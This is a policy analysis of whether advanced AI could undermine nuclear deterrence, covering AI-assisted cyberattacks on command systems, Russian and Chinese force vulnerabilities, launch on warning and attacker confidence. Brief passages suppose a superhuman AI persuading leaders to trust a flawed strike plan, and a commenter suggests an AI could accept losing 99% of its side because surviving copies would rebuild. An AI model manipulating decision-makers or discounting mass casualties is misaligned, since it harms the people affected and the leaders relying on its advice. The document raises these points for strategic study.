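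The written testimony of Mitre, a vice president at RAND, describes a narrower attack, one that "completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike." A country hit this way would lose its ability to hack back, but it could still have all its missiles and the means to order their launch. The example suggests that people at RAND take seriously the possibility of a sudden, decisive advance in hacking, but it includes no date or claim that such an advance would defeat NC3.

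### What the 2026 tests included

By 2026 AI had become good enough at hacking that Mitre's example no longer seemed far-fetched. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI agents can carry out attacks from beginning to end on simulated networks. One test is a 32-step attack on an imitation of a company's network. In its April 2026 evaluation of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the institute reported that the model was the first to complete this attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders.

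In February 2026, OpenAI for the first time treated a new model as having "High" cyber capability under its April 2025 safety framework. The framework reserves the next level, "Critical," for models that can, for example, find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

These results make it more plausible that AI will soon surpass the best human hackers at finding flaws. They are less informative about the other work involved in an attack on NC3.

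| | Simulated company network | Isolated nuclear network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The agent is already connected | The attacker must first get across a physical gap |
| Equipment | Mostly familiar software | Old, secret or purpose-built systems |
| Practice | Repeated attempts | One attempt at the complete attack |
| Being noticed | No penalty | The defender closes the gap, or a crisis begins |
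| Success | Reaching one goal | Blocking every route for an order, for long enough |

Delaney mentions thorough isolation as a defense against disabling cyberattacks. A country can disconnect a command center's computers from the internet, but submarines and missile trucks must still receive their orders by radio. Encryption protects the content of those signals but doesn't guarantee that they arrive.

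### Whether the defender eventually gains

In *AI 2027*, American officials ask whether a short lead in AI could leave an opponent defenseless, but the cyberwar in the slowdown ending does not do that to China. By December 2027, the two countries are in what Kokotajlo and colleagues call a "cyberwarfare deadlock." American attacks and China's precautions against them slow Chinese AI research by about 25%. By February 2028, the American AI is better than any human expert at nearly everything, hundreds of thousands of copies are available for the campaign, and Chinese AI research is slowed by 40%.

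The target is China's most secure computing site, probably the closest thing in the story to an isolated military network. The most promising attacks go through its suppliers, its few human workers and its power supply, but the site still runs at more than half its former pace. A nuclear force that lost 40% of its ability to communicate could still retaliate. A much more capable AI might do better later in 2028, but the story doesn't show one shutting down NC3.

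In a note on the deadlock, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they expect the balance to favor defense eventually as AI improves. They base this on *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe 2019), which examines what happens when both sides search harder for flaws in the same software. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender hasn't found and fixed. At low levels of effort, extra searching by both sides helps the attacker, because the defender has found so few flaws. As effort increases, the defender eventually finds nearly all of them, leaving little to exploit.

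In a simplified version, a system has ten flaws, the two sides search independently with equal skill, and the defender fixes everything it finds.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a usable one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

An attack on NC3 would need flaws in many systems. If it needed a usable flaw in each of ten separate systems, the attacker would have all ten 56% of the time when both sides had found half the flaws, but less than 1% of the time when both had found 90%. The defender would therefore benefit much sooner than the table suggests.

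The result depends on both sides improving together. If the attacker finds 99% of the flaws and the defender only 50%, the attacker is almost certain to have a usable flaw in any one system and has a 99% chance of having one in all ten. A large lead in AI could therefore give the attacker a temporary advantage, even if the theory is right about the long run. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives no estimate of how long the advantage would last.

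The model also assumes that the defender can fix the flaws it finds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the same theory to organizations that lag behind in technology, and a nuclear command system that runs on decades-old equipment may have a similar problem. Engineers can't take a warning radar out of service whenever they find a flaw, and they must make sure that a repair doesn't prevent a legitimate launch or permit an accidental one. AI might find a thousand flaws in a week that would take the military years to repair.

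The defender, however, has the designs, source code and equipment, so it can let an AI search a copy of the real system. The attacker's AI has to work from whatever the attacker's spies have collected. A defender with somewhat weaker AI might therefore find more of the flaws, provided its officials are willing to give the AI access to their most secret systems.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and cyberattack, says the balance between attack and defense isn't fixed in advance and will vary from one tool to another. A Belfer Center brief goes further and argues that the balance is meaningful only for particular operations against particular adversaries. A general forecast about hacking is therefore a poor guide to the security of NC3. AI could make banks and power companies much easier to attack while a small, simple and well-guarded nuclear network remained secure.

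### An early date that is hard to check

If superintelligence arrived in December 2027, as in *AI 2027*, an attacker that already had the access it needed might be able to disrupt a rival's NC3 during 2028. An attacker that started without access and needed two years would be ready around the end of 2029. No other route has a plausible date this early, because the others all require an attacker to build and deploy equipment. Software can be copied in seconds, and an attack that works on one link may work on every other link of the same design.

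These dates are for a partial and temporary disruption. A splendid first strike would also have to destroy the weapons before orders got through again. That would require finding submarines and missile trucks, which the attacker probably won't be able to do well enough until the 2030s at the earliest.

A lasting disruption could make those searches easier, however. If a country's launchers received no orders for three days, the attacker could strike, look for survivors and strike again, as the coalition tried to do in Iraq. It would not need to locate every launcher at once. This is the best argument that AI-assisted hacking could make a disarming strike possible sooner, but it applies only to forces whose crews cannot or will not launch without new orders.

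The same features that make an early date possible also make that date almost impossible to verify. Outsiders can count satellite launches and watch shipyards, but they can't see software hidden in a secret network. A defender that searches its systems and finds no such software can't be sure it isn't there. The attacker can't demonstrate its access without giving the defender a chance to remove it.

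Fearon adds that an attacker also has to worry about its own networks. If both countries have superhuman hackers, neither can be sure that its sensors and missiles will work when needed. This might make both more reluctant to start a war, but the uncertainty could also cause one. The Belfer Center brief warns that a country can easily mistake defensive spying for preparation to attack. A government that discovered an intruder in its nuclear command system would have to decide, perhaps during a crisis, whether a first strike was about to follow.

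Governments may act on the danger of a cyberattack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) without knowing whether that danger exists. If 2028 passes without an attack on any country's NC3, outsiders won't be able to tell whether an attack was impossible or whether a government had the means and chose not to use them.

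## Russia and China: how the two forces differ as targets

Russia keeps most of its long-range missiles armed and ready to fire, and about 70% of its deployed warheads are on submarines and trucks. China has about a seventh as many warheads and keeps nearly all of them in storage. However, it has far more silos than Russia, and its force is growing fast. An attacker could be close to disarming one country but far from disarming the other.

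### The two forces in 2026

Staff at the Federation of American Scientists estimate both arsenals from satellite images, official statements and conversations with officials. The table uses *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, both by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues. The launcher totals are sums from the accompanying tables, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* and *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*.

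| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the stockpile | About 4,400 | About 620 |
| Warheads on long-range missiles or at bomber bases | About 1,796 | Perhaps 34 |
| Silos for long-range missiles | 126 | 343, many probably empty |
| Trucks for long-range missiles | 198 | 132 |
| Missile submarines | 13, about two of them in overhaul | 6 |
| Trucks usually in the field | 9 to 27 in 2006 | No reliable count |
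| Submarines usually at sea | No reliable count | Often one, sometimes none |

Official US totals are close to these. In March 2026 US Strategic Command put Russia's arsenal at about 4,600 warheads, the first figure the US government had given in more than 30 years. The Pentagon put China's in the "low 600s" through 2024. It also estimates that China has 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles. Kristensen and colleagues count 475 launchers.

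The figures in the last two rows are the least certain and matter a great deal in a surprise attack. The Russian truck figure comes from Blair and Chen's sources, who said that one to three regiments of nine launchers were usually in the field. If Russia still keeps just one regiment there, that regiment now carries up to 27 warheads, because the newer Yars missile can carry three. On March 8, 2026, satellite images showed all six Chinese missile submarines in port or at a shipyard.

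The table leaves out shorter-range weapons, for which Russia has nearly 1,800 warheads. China has perhaps 100 warheads for its DF-26 missiles, which can reach Guam. An attacker that protected its own cities might still lose its bases and allies to these weapons.

### Russia: armed submarines and a backup order

Russia's 11 working submarines carry about 704 warheads, or 64 each. Their missiles can reach the United States from Russia's own side of the Arctic and from the Sea of Okhotsk, so the submarines don't have to pass through straits that NATO or Japan watches. Russia guards these patrol areas, called *bastions*, with attack submarines, surface ships and aircraft. In the Arctic, ice also hides submarines from satellites and keeps surface ships away. To fire, a submarine can break through thin ice or find an opening.

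Russia's ballistic missile submarines have two main bases, one near Murmansk and one in Kamchatka, so drones trying to follow every boat out of port would have only two places to watch.

The trucks carry another 558 warheads. They form 22 regiments of nine launchers each, so an attacker that struck before they dispersed would need to hit about 22 groups of garrison buildings. Some garrisons are still too small for their new equipment, and Kristensen and colleagues report support vehicles parked outside under camouflage nets. At least five of the truck divisions have a laser called Peresvet, which may be able to blind spy satellites while the launchers move.

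Early warning is a weaker point for Russia, which had no working satellites to detect missile launches for much of 2015. It launched six replacements between 2015 and 2022, but each can watch the United States for only part of its orbit, so losing one or two could leave gaps. Ground radars would still detect an attack, but later. In May 2024, a Ukrainian drone damaged one of those radars at Armavir in southern Russia.

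Ukraine also provided the closest real example of the infiltrating drones that Aschenbrenner describes. In June 2025, it smuggled small drones into Russia and attacked air bases, destroying seven Tu-95 bombers. The bombers were parked in the open, and a missile in a silo would be much harder to damage. But the operation showed that cheap drones can reach deep into a nuclear-armed country and destroy part of its nuclear force without warning. Russia has since moved most of its Tu-95s to a base in the far east.

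An attack on Russia's command system would have to deal with *Perimeter*, a backup launch system that the Soviet Union put into service in 1985. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the military leadership, a crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they flew over the country, the rockets would broadcast launch orders to the surviving forces. Despite its nickname, "Dead Hand," Perimeter still needs people to make the final decision in his account.

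The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Kristensen and colleagues report that a regiment at Yurya, east of Moscow, recently received the new Sirena-M missile, which they believe is a backup transmitter of launch codes. Analysts usually consider these missiles part of Perimeter.

Such a backup is valuable because Russia's normal chain of command is narrow. Only three people are thought to have the briefcases used to authorize a launch, and President Putin's order needs a second signature from one of the other two. An attacker that killed all three, or cut their communications, would still have to stop the rockets. But Yurya has only three Sirena-M launchers, which an attacker would try to destroy first, and Perimeter might be off when a surprise peacetime attack began.

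### China: many silos and few armed missiles

China's greatest weakness in a surprise attack is that most of its missiles have no warheads on them. It keeps the warheads in regional depots and a central store in the Qinling mountains. An attacker could concentrate on those sites and the roads and railways that connect them to the missile brigades. Even if the bunkers were too deep to destroy, blocking their entrances might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to hunt for the missile trucks.

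This weakness would shrink in a crisis. China plans to raise its alert level in stages, and Kristensen and colleagues think an attack would probably follow a period of tension that gave China time to arm its missiles. They add that Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers make him less likely to hand over warheads in normal times. The US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) reports that three members of the Central Military Commission, which controls the warheads, were removed or apparently suspended between October 2023 and early 2025.

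The silos pose the opposite problem for an attacker because there are so many of them. Since 2020 China has built 320 in three desert fields: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is also expanding its older group of silos for liquid-fueled missiles from 18 to 48. The new silos are about 3 kilometers apart, too far for one warhead to destroy two, and are out of range of American conventional cruise missiles.

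The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos with missiles. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in images from several satellite companies, though they don't rule it out. An attacker that couldn't tell which silos were empty would have to hit them all. At two warheads each, destroying 343 silos would take 686 warheads, or 44% of the number New START allowed the United States to deploy.

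The silos may also have been less reliable than they looked. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that corruption had left some with lids that didn't work properly. That spring, covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably for repairs.

China's truck-mounted launchers can hide in tunnels across large mountain ranges. Kristensen and colleagues say this makes it "impossible" to stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles, but they give no calculation. Even if the tunnels survived, an attacker could try to collapse the entrances, as Israel did in Iran, and China would then need to dig its launchers out before the attacker struck again. But the attacker would have to know about every entrance, and any launcher already outside could fire.

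China is much weaker than Russia at sea. Kristensen and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate that the first Type 094 submarines were 100 times as loud as the quietest Russian or American ones. If the estimate refers to sound power, a searcher could hear them from about ten times as far away. Later boats are probably quieter.

China would probably keep its ballistic missile submarines in protected waters during a war, but the two likely areas, the South China Sea and the Bohai Sea, both have drawbacks. The submarines' JL-3 missiles can't reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, and from the Bohai, farther north, they can reach only its northwestern part. The Bohai is easy to guard because Chinese territory almost surrounds it, but its average depth is only about 18 meters, which leaves a large submarine little room to hide.

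China is also preparing to launch on warning, which it calls "early warning counterstrike." It probably had five warning satellites by early 2025. Summarizing the Pentagon's findings, Erickson (2025) says China can detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and issue an alert within three to four minutes. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation.

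Kristensen and colleagues caution that none of this proves a formal change of policy. A rapid launch also requires missiles already fitted with warheads, so China can't rely on it while keeping most of its warheads in storage.

### Wu Riqiang's model

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese nuclear scholar Wu Riqiang used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to examine how well China's force would have survived a Soviet strike in 1984 and American strikes in 2000 and 2010. He concluded that China's ability to retaliate "has been and remains far from assured."

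Wu thinks China could still deter an attack. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, he argues that China relies on "first strike uncertainty", meaning it doesn't have to guarantee retaliation as long as the attacker can't be confident of preventing it. A 2019 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory summary of a talk he gave says China puts political control of its weapons ahead of their survival. That helps explain why it kept its warheads in storage for so long.

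Such a model must account for China's later buildup. In January 2020, SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, counted 188 Chinese land-based launchers with 172 warheads. By 2026, the Federation counted 775 launchers and 509 warheads, including those for shorter-range missiles. The two organizations' estimates aren't exactly comparable, but the attacker clearly has many more targets. It also has less time to hit them, because China can now detect an attack sooner. China's practice of storing its warheads has changed much less.

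In the 2019 talk, Wu judged it "highly unlikely" that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level. The growth since then supports him. But his model rated the 2010 level as already "far from assured", so he was predicting only that a weak deterrent wouldn't get weaker. He based this on China's economic and technical capacity, which would matter less if the United States gained a very large lead in AI.

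### Which route matters most against each country

A simple calculation shows which forces each country's surviving weapons would belong to. It assumes that both countries are on full alert, with their trucks dispersed, their working submarines at sea and their available warheads on missiles, and that neither fires before the strike lands. The attacker destroys 90% of the trucks and submarines and 99% of the silos. These rates are invented, and 90% would be far better than any attacker has clearly achieved against dispersed launchers. The calculation leaves out bombers.

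| Warheads that survive, on average | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| On submarines | 70 | 7 |
| On trucks | 56 | 19 |
| In silos | 3 | 2 |
| Total | About 130 | About 28 |

Finding submarines matters more against Russia than against China. An attacker with an independent 90% chance of destroying each of 11 Russian submarines would still have a 69% chance of missing at least one. A surviving Russian submarine would carry 64 warheads, compared with about 12 on a Chinese one. Better drones and sonar would therefore reduce Russia's ability to retaliate more than China's, but they would probably work against China first because its submarines are louder.

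Trucks carry the largest share of China's surviving weapons in this example and the second-largest share of Russia's. To find China's trucks, an attacker would have to watch tunnel entrances as well as roads. Russia hides more of its trucks in forests, where better radar coverage might help an attacker sooner.

Missile defense looks much more promising against China than against Russia. China's 28 surviving warheads would be on about 22 missiles, roughly twice the ten that CBO's $1.2 trillion system could engage at once. If the attack came in peacetime, while most Chinese warheads were in storage, fewer missiles might survive. Russia's 130 surviving warheads would come from the Arctic, the Pacific and inland forests, along with any decoys.

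**Disabling NC3.** A cyberattack might also achieve more against China than against Russia, because delaying an order could keep China's warheads in their depots as well as its missiles on their launchers. Authority in China is highly centralized, and the country isn't publicly known to have anything like Russia's Perimeter system. Against Russia, the attacker would have to disable Perimeter and cut off forces that can fire within minutes of receiving an order. But the US Department of Defense says the Chinese military has its own vast fiber-optic network across the mainland, which an outsider can't reach by radio.

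### New START's expiry and the forces of the 2030s

New START expired in February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, but Washington rejected an offer to maintain them.

Russia has about 810 long-range warheads in storage that it could add to its deployed forces. The Federation's table implies that about 386 are for bombers, 224 for submarines, 200 for missiles in silos, and none for missiles on trucks. Arming the bombers would take hours or days, the submarines months, and the land-based missiles possibly years. A Borei submarine, Russia's newest type, would then carry 96 warheads instead of 64, so one that survived an attack could retaliate with more. The United States can also add warheads now,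 which would help it attack the areas where missile trucks might be hiding.

Russia's launchers will probably change less than China's by 2035. Russia plans to replace today's mixed fleet of 13 submarines with 12 Boreis, each of which has taken about eight years to build. Its new Sarmat missile was due in 2018 but was still not on duty in March 2026.

China's force is harder to predict. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would require China to add about 95 a year from mid-2026. In 2022 the Pentagon also projected about 1,500 by 2035, but it has left that figure out of its last three reports. Kristensen and colleagues think 1,500 is possible if China produces more plutonium. American forecasts have been far too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and China still has fewer than that.

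New warheads would add more to China's surviving force on trucks or submarines than in silos. If China added 380 warheads, about 38 more would survive the attack in the example if they were all on trucks or submarines, compared with about four more if they were all in silos. Silos are still useful for absorbing an attacker's warheads, and they would be much more useful if China could fire before the strike landed.

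China also plans a quieter submarine, the Type 096, and may eventually have eight to ten missile submarines in all. In 2024, the Pentagon expected construction to start "soon," so the new class may contribute little before the 2030s. An attacker that waited for better AI could face a Chinese force with more warheads, higher readiness and quieter submarines.

### A strike on China leaves Russia's arsenal

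China is the main rival in both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, but the date when the United States might disarm China would not mark the end of nuclear deterrence. After a perfect strike on China, Russia would still have about 1,796 deployed warheads and strong reason to send its submarines to sea and its missile trucks into the forest.

An American strike on China could bring Russia into the war. American land-based missiles would fly over Russia on their way to China, and Russia's 2024 doctrine allows a nuclear response to reliable data that missiles are attacking Russia or its allies. Russian commanders would have only minutes to work out where the missiles were going. The United States could avoid flying over Russia by launching from submarines in the Pacific instead, but it would have fewer weapons for the attack.

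Attacking both countries at once would avoid giving Russia time to prepare, but it would require many more warheads and much wider sensor coverage. Aiming two warheads at every Russian and Chinese silo would take 938 warheads, not counting those needed for missile trucks, submarine bases and command posts. The sensors would have to cover the Arctic, the Sea of Okhotsk, China's coastal waters and the roads of both countries on the same day. If the attacker had a 90% chance of disarming each country, and the outcomes were independent, it would have an 81% chance of disarming both.

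China could be vulnerable earlier than Russia, especially to a surprise attack while its warheads are in storage and its submarines are noisy. That would give the United States a dangerous advantage over China, but to achieve nuclear primacy, the United States would also have to defeat the Russian submarines under the Arctic ice.

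## Countermeasures, launch on warning and the attacker's confidence

Russia and China could respond while an attacker built the drones, satellites and interceptors it needed to disarm them. Some responses take days and others take most of a decade, so a defender's chances depend on which ones it needs. The attacker has to decide how sure of success it must be before risking its own cities.

### What a defender can do in days, months and years

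The last column of the table is a judgment about how well each response would hold up against an attacker with much better AI.

| Response | Time needed | What the attacker must then do | Value to a state far behind in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send trucks and submarines out of their bases | Hours to days | Find them, which takes two to four years of building for submarines alone, on Pimpale's estimate | High until the sensors exist |
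| Launch on warning | Days, if the missiles are armed and the warning system works | Strike within minutes or avoid detection | High |
| Netting, decoys and jamming | Weeks to months | Retrain its software or build new sensors | High for solid cover, lower for decoys |
| Let more commanders order a launch | Weeks to months | Destroy the weapons, because cutting off the leaders is no longer enough | High, but dangerous |
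| Build silos and missile trucks | Two to eight years | Add warheads and interceptors | Falls as the attacker's costs fall |
| Build anti-satellite weapons | Years, unless it already has them | Launch replacements | Moderate |
| Build a new class of submarine | Five to seven years | Improve its sensors in the meantime | Low |

The defender can start only when it notices the threat. If an attacker needs three years to build its systems and the defender notices after one, the defender has two years left. That is enough time for everything in the top four rows and perhaps for some new silos, but not for a submarine.

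Sending forces out of their bases requires no AI and defeats a plan that depends on catching them there, but it is hard to keep up for years. From 1961 to 1968 the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. The flights stopped after crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium. Submarines also need repairs and crews need rest, so a state facing a long-term threat could probably keep only part of its force out at any time.

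Physical cover is more dependable than decoys against an attacker with better AI. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar no matter how good the attacker's software is. A decoy works only while it fools that software, and the defender may never learn that it has stopped working. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette 2026) recommends, among other things, that the American military use AI for deception. Russia would find that harder if, as Pimpale expects, its military relies on open-source models several years behind the best.

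Giving more commanders the authority to launch would weaken any plan to cut off a country's leaders. American presidents have delegated some of this authority in the past, though the details are secret. According to Rehman's essay for the Modern War Institute, North Korea went further in 2022 and announced that an attack endangering its nuclear command would trigger an automatic strike. Both arrangements carry the risk of accidental war that worries Goldstein and Salib.

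Building more weapons works well at first. China dug most of its 320 new silos in two or three years, and an attacker needs about two warheads for each. But Pimpale points out that past arms races ended when they became too expensive for both sides. If AI keeps lowering one side's costs, that side has less reason to stop.

Anti-satellite weapons could be quicker for Russia and China, which have both destroyed their own satellites in tests. Shooting down 2,100 small radar satellites one at a time would take at least one successful shot for each. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, which could disable many satellites at once, probably including some of Russia's own. But the defender might not need to destroy every satellite. If jamming hid a launcher for an hour and it was free to drive in any direction, the attacker would need about 144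 warheads to cover the area the launcher could have reached.

A desperate state could also threaten to explode high-fallout bombs on its own territory, which would require no missiles. Pimpale thinks this could kill tens of thousands to millions of people in the attacking country, depending on the number of bombs and how well people protected themselves. But the bombs would be at fixed sites that an attacker could strike first, and they would kill many more of the defender's own people.

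### Launch on warning

Launch on warning is the cheapest response for a state that already has armed silo missiles and a working warning system, because the state mainly has to change its orders. It protects the missiles from any detected attack that takes longer than the decision to fire. If the attacker used slow cruise missiles or struck in several waves, many silos would be empty by the time its weapons arrived. Launch on warning does not protect against attacks that the warning system misses, such as sabotage by small drones.

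States have been reluctant to depend on launch on warning. Under a 1981 directive, the United States would not rely on launching missiles on warning, but would keep Soviet planners unsure what it would do. In 1997 a White House official said the policy was to confirm actual explosions before retaliating. Pimpale thinks this is very likely still American policy, and suspects that Russia and China might also wait for at least one explosion, but an attacker could not count on any of these states waiting.

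Pimpale argues that an attacker could defeat launch on warning because it depends on several steps. Sensors must detect and report the attack, leaders must interpret the report and decide, the order must reach the crews, and the missiles must clear their silos. A long enough delay at any step leaves the missiles in the ground. The attacker could fire from close by, disrupt communications or kill the leaders. He guesses that killing the leaders would add about ten minutes while someone else took over.

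The time available is already short. China can reportedly issue an alert within about four minutes of a launch. That leaves 26 minutes if the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, but only six if it comes from a nearby submarine and takes ten. Lieber and Press assumed that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to respond.

Pimpale's argument about silos is persuasive if their owner keeps its present procedures. But if the attacker had destroyed 90% of the 126 silos when the order reached Russia's crews, 12 or 13 missiles could still launch, which would be a serious problem for the attacker. The defender can also shorten its procedures. Pimpale reports that fear of an American strike on China's leaders was allegedly one reason China moved toward launch on warning.

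Shorter procedures make accidental war more likely because they leave people less time to doubt a false warning. People had that time in 1979, when someone loaded an exercise tape into an American warning computer, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. They also had it in 1980, when a faulty chip caused more false warnings, and in 1983, when a Soviet satellite registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

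Suppose a serious false alarm happens once every five years on average. If leaders with 26 minutes to decide would launch by mistake in 1% of these alarms, the chance of an accidental war over 20 years is about 4%. If having only six minutes raises the 1% to 5%, that chance rises to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a government might accept some risk of losing its silos rather than rely on launch on warning. An attacker that reduces its rival's warning time also puts its own cities in more danger, possibly years before it can carry out a disarming strike.

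### How sure the attacker must be

The confidence an attacker needs depends on what its leaders expect to happen if they wait. In a simple model, a failed first strike costs the attacker as much as being attacked first, and a successful one costs it nothing. Striking then looks better than waiting when

P > 1 − q

where *P* is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation and *q* is the chance that the rival will attack anyway. In a quiet year, when leaders put *q* at 1%, they would need to be more than 99% sure of success. In a crisis, when they put it at 30%, 70% would be enough. The real threshold could be lower still, because a rival that had lost most of its weapons would do less damage. Moral objections and fear of other nuclear powers would raise it.

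The claim that an attacker must be almost certain of success is therefore most convincing in peacetime. In a crisis, an attacker needs less confidence to strike, but the defender also moves its trucks and submarines out of their bases, which makes the attack less likely to succeed.

Even 70% would be hard to justify without a rehearsal. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, lists the impossibility of realistic testing among the main obstacles to a reliable disarming strike. An attacker could run millions of simulations, but they would contain only what their designers knew or thought to include.

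Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20% chance that the plan has a hidden flaw that would spare part of the enemy's force. If the simulation doesn't include the flaw, simulated attacks will succeed whether or not the flaw exists, so the leader should still put the risk at 20%. If a test against real submarines has an even chance of exposing the flaw, passing it should lower the estimate to about 11%, and passing a second, independent test should lower it to about 6%. But peacetime tests can't lower the risk from flaws that appear only in wartime.

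The plan could also leak. Pimpale considers coordination the biggest uncertainty in defeating launch on warning, because the attack would take months of preparation by several branches of the military. If 1,000 people knew the plan and each had a 0.1% chance of giving it away, there would be a 63% chance of a leak. If AI did enough of the planning to cut the number to 100, the chance would fall to about 10%. The defender would also be watching for subtle signs of a first strike. Soviet intelligence looked for signs of an American one in the 1980s through Operation RYAN, and AI would make that kind of search much easier.

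A superhuman AI might persuade leaders to trust the plan anyway. It could suggest flaws that no human planner had considered and design tests to look for them. It might also correctly predict, for a whole year, when and where each enemy submarine would return to port. That would be strong evidence that it could follow ordinary patrols, but would reveal little about what the crews would do in a war. Leaders who had seen the AI succeed at everything else might overlook this limitation.

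Leaders could ask another AI to check the advice. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* tentatively predicts that AI advisers would protect them from manipulation by other AI systems. A second AI might catch a dishonest or careless argument, but it wouldn't supply missing facts, and two systems that relied on the same intelligence data could make the same mistake.

### How many surviving warheads deter

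People disagree widely about how much retaliation is enough. In the 1960s the American defense secretary Robert McNamara wanted to be able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, which would take hundreds of warheads. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that political leaders would see even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic mistake. The American policy of damage limitation falls between these two.

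Pimpale says much depends on whether the attacker would tolerate losing "a city or two," and thinks authoritarian governments and countries already at war might be more willing to do so. In a comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author similarly says that a democratic United States would attack China only if it were basically certain of avoiding a catastrophic response, while a government that cared mainly about its long-term position would accept more damage. Another commenter suggests that an AI could accept losing 99% of its own side because the surviving copies could rebuild.

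The table shows how much this matters for the earlier example of a country with 53 hidden trucks and submarines. It again assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Surviving platforms the attacker can tolerate | Chance of success if it destroys each with 90% probability | Chance if it destroys each with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 59% |
| 1 | 3% | 90% |
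| 5 | 56% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 99% | Over 99% |

An attacker that destroys each platform with only 90% probability is nearly certain to leave ten or fewer intact. If it could accept retaliation from ten platforms, or intercept their missiles, it would not need better sensors. This is the strongest objection to the view that a disarming strike must be almost perfect. The objection applies mainly to trucks with one warhead each, because a single Russian submarine carries 64. A flaw shared by all the attacks could also leave far more than ten platforms intact.

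The two extreme answers also imply different dates. If Bundy was right, even one surviving truck could deter an attack, and Russia and China would probably keep their deterrents for a long time. By McNamara's standard, China doesn't have enough warheads to deter the United States today. The United States hasn't attacked China, which fits Bundy's view better, though there are many other reasons not to start a nuclear war.

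An attacker might also hope that the defender would choose not to retaliate. Pimpale suggests that very accurate, low-yield weapons could destroy an arsenal while killing tens of thousands of civilians instead of millions. A president who had lost most of the country's weapons but few of its cities might then negotiate, because firing the rest would invite the destruction of those cities. That is plausible for a rational leader, but the attacker would be staking its own cities on one person's decision after a nuclear attack. The attacker would also have to leave that person alive and able to surrender, so it couldn't delay a launch by killing the leaders.

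### Fear before capability

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, American officials worry about nuclear deterrence in August 2027, more than a year before new weapons appear. Pimpale also expects threatened states to start arming before the attacker finishes any of its large projects.

Two contributors to Kreps and colleagues warn that a state could go further and attack. Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike could motivate preventive action even if the strike were technically impossible. Brundage thinks a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how capable a rival's AI is, so she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. But a faster race would also give defenders less time to respond.

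RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a race to artificial general intelligence. Participants' views on how much a country would gain by getting there first influenced how seriously they considered options that could make a US–China crisis more dangerous. An exercise can't show what real governments would do, but the participants were reacting to an expected advantage that nobody had demonstrated.

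A frightened state could attack the rival's AI projects instead of its weapons. This is the "mutual assured AI malfunction" that Delaney assessed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who introduced the concept, think the threat of sabotage could deter bids for AI dominance. Sabotage has to come early to work. Pimpale points out that running a finished model takes relatively little compute, so destroying data centers after the rival has trained one would mainly slow the next model. States would therefore tend to face the most dangerous decisions when they have the least evidence about the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats.

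An agreement would be difficult because the leading country expects to be in a stronger position later. Pimpale thinks it would therefore demand large concessions, and that the weaker country should accept them early because the terms would only get worse. The leader could also break its promise once it was further ahead. He suggests that it put up collateral, such as the designs of its previous generation of missiles, which the weaker country would receive if the leader cheated. Collateral is a reasonable response to the risk of cheating, but a leader far enough ahead might not mind giving up old designs.

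In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a policy that depends less on a rival's cooperation. They draw on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled forces as those forces change. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster during the race to advanced AI and keep options open for later, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

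The part about resilience is easier to support on grounds of stability. A rival has less reason to attempt sabotage that would achieve little, and an American government that could recover from an attack would have less reason to panic. The military part could have mixed effects. Better concealment for American submarines would threaten nobody, but Beijing might see a missile defense built to counter new Chinese weapons as preparation for a first strike.
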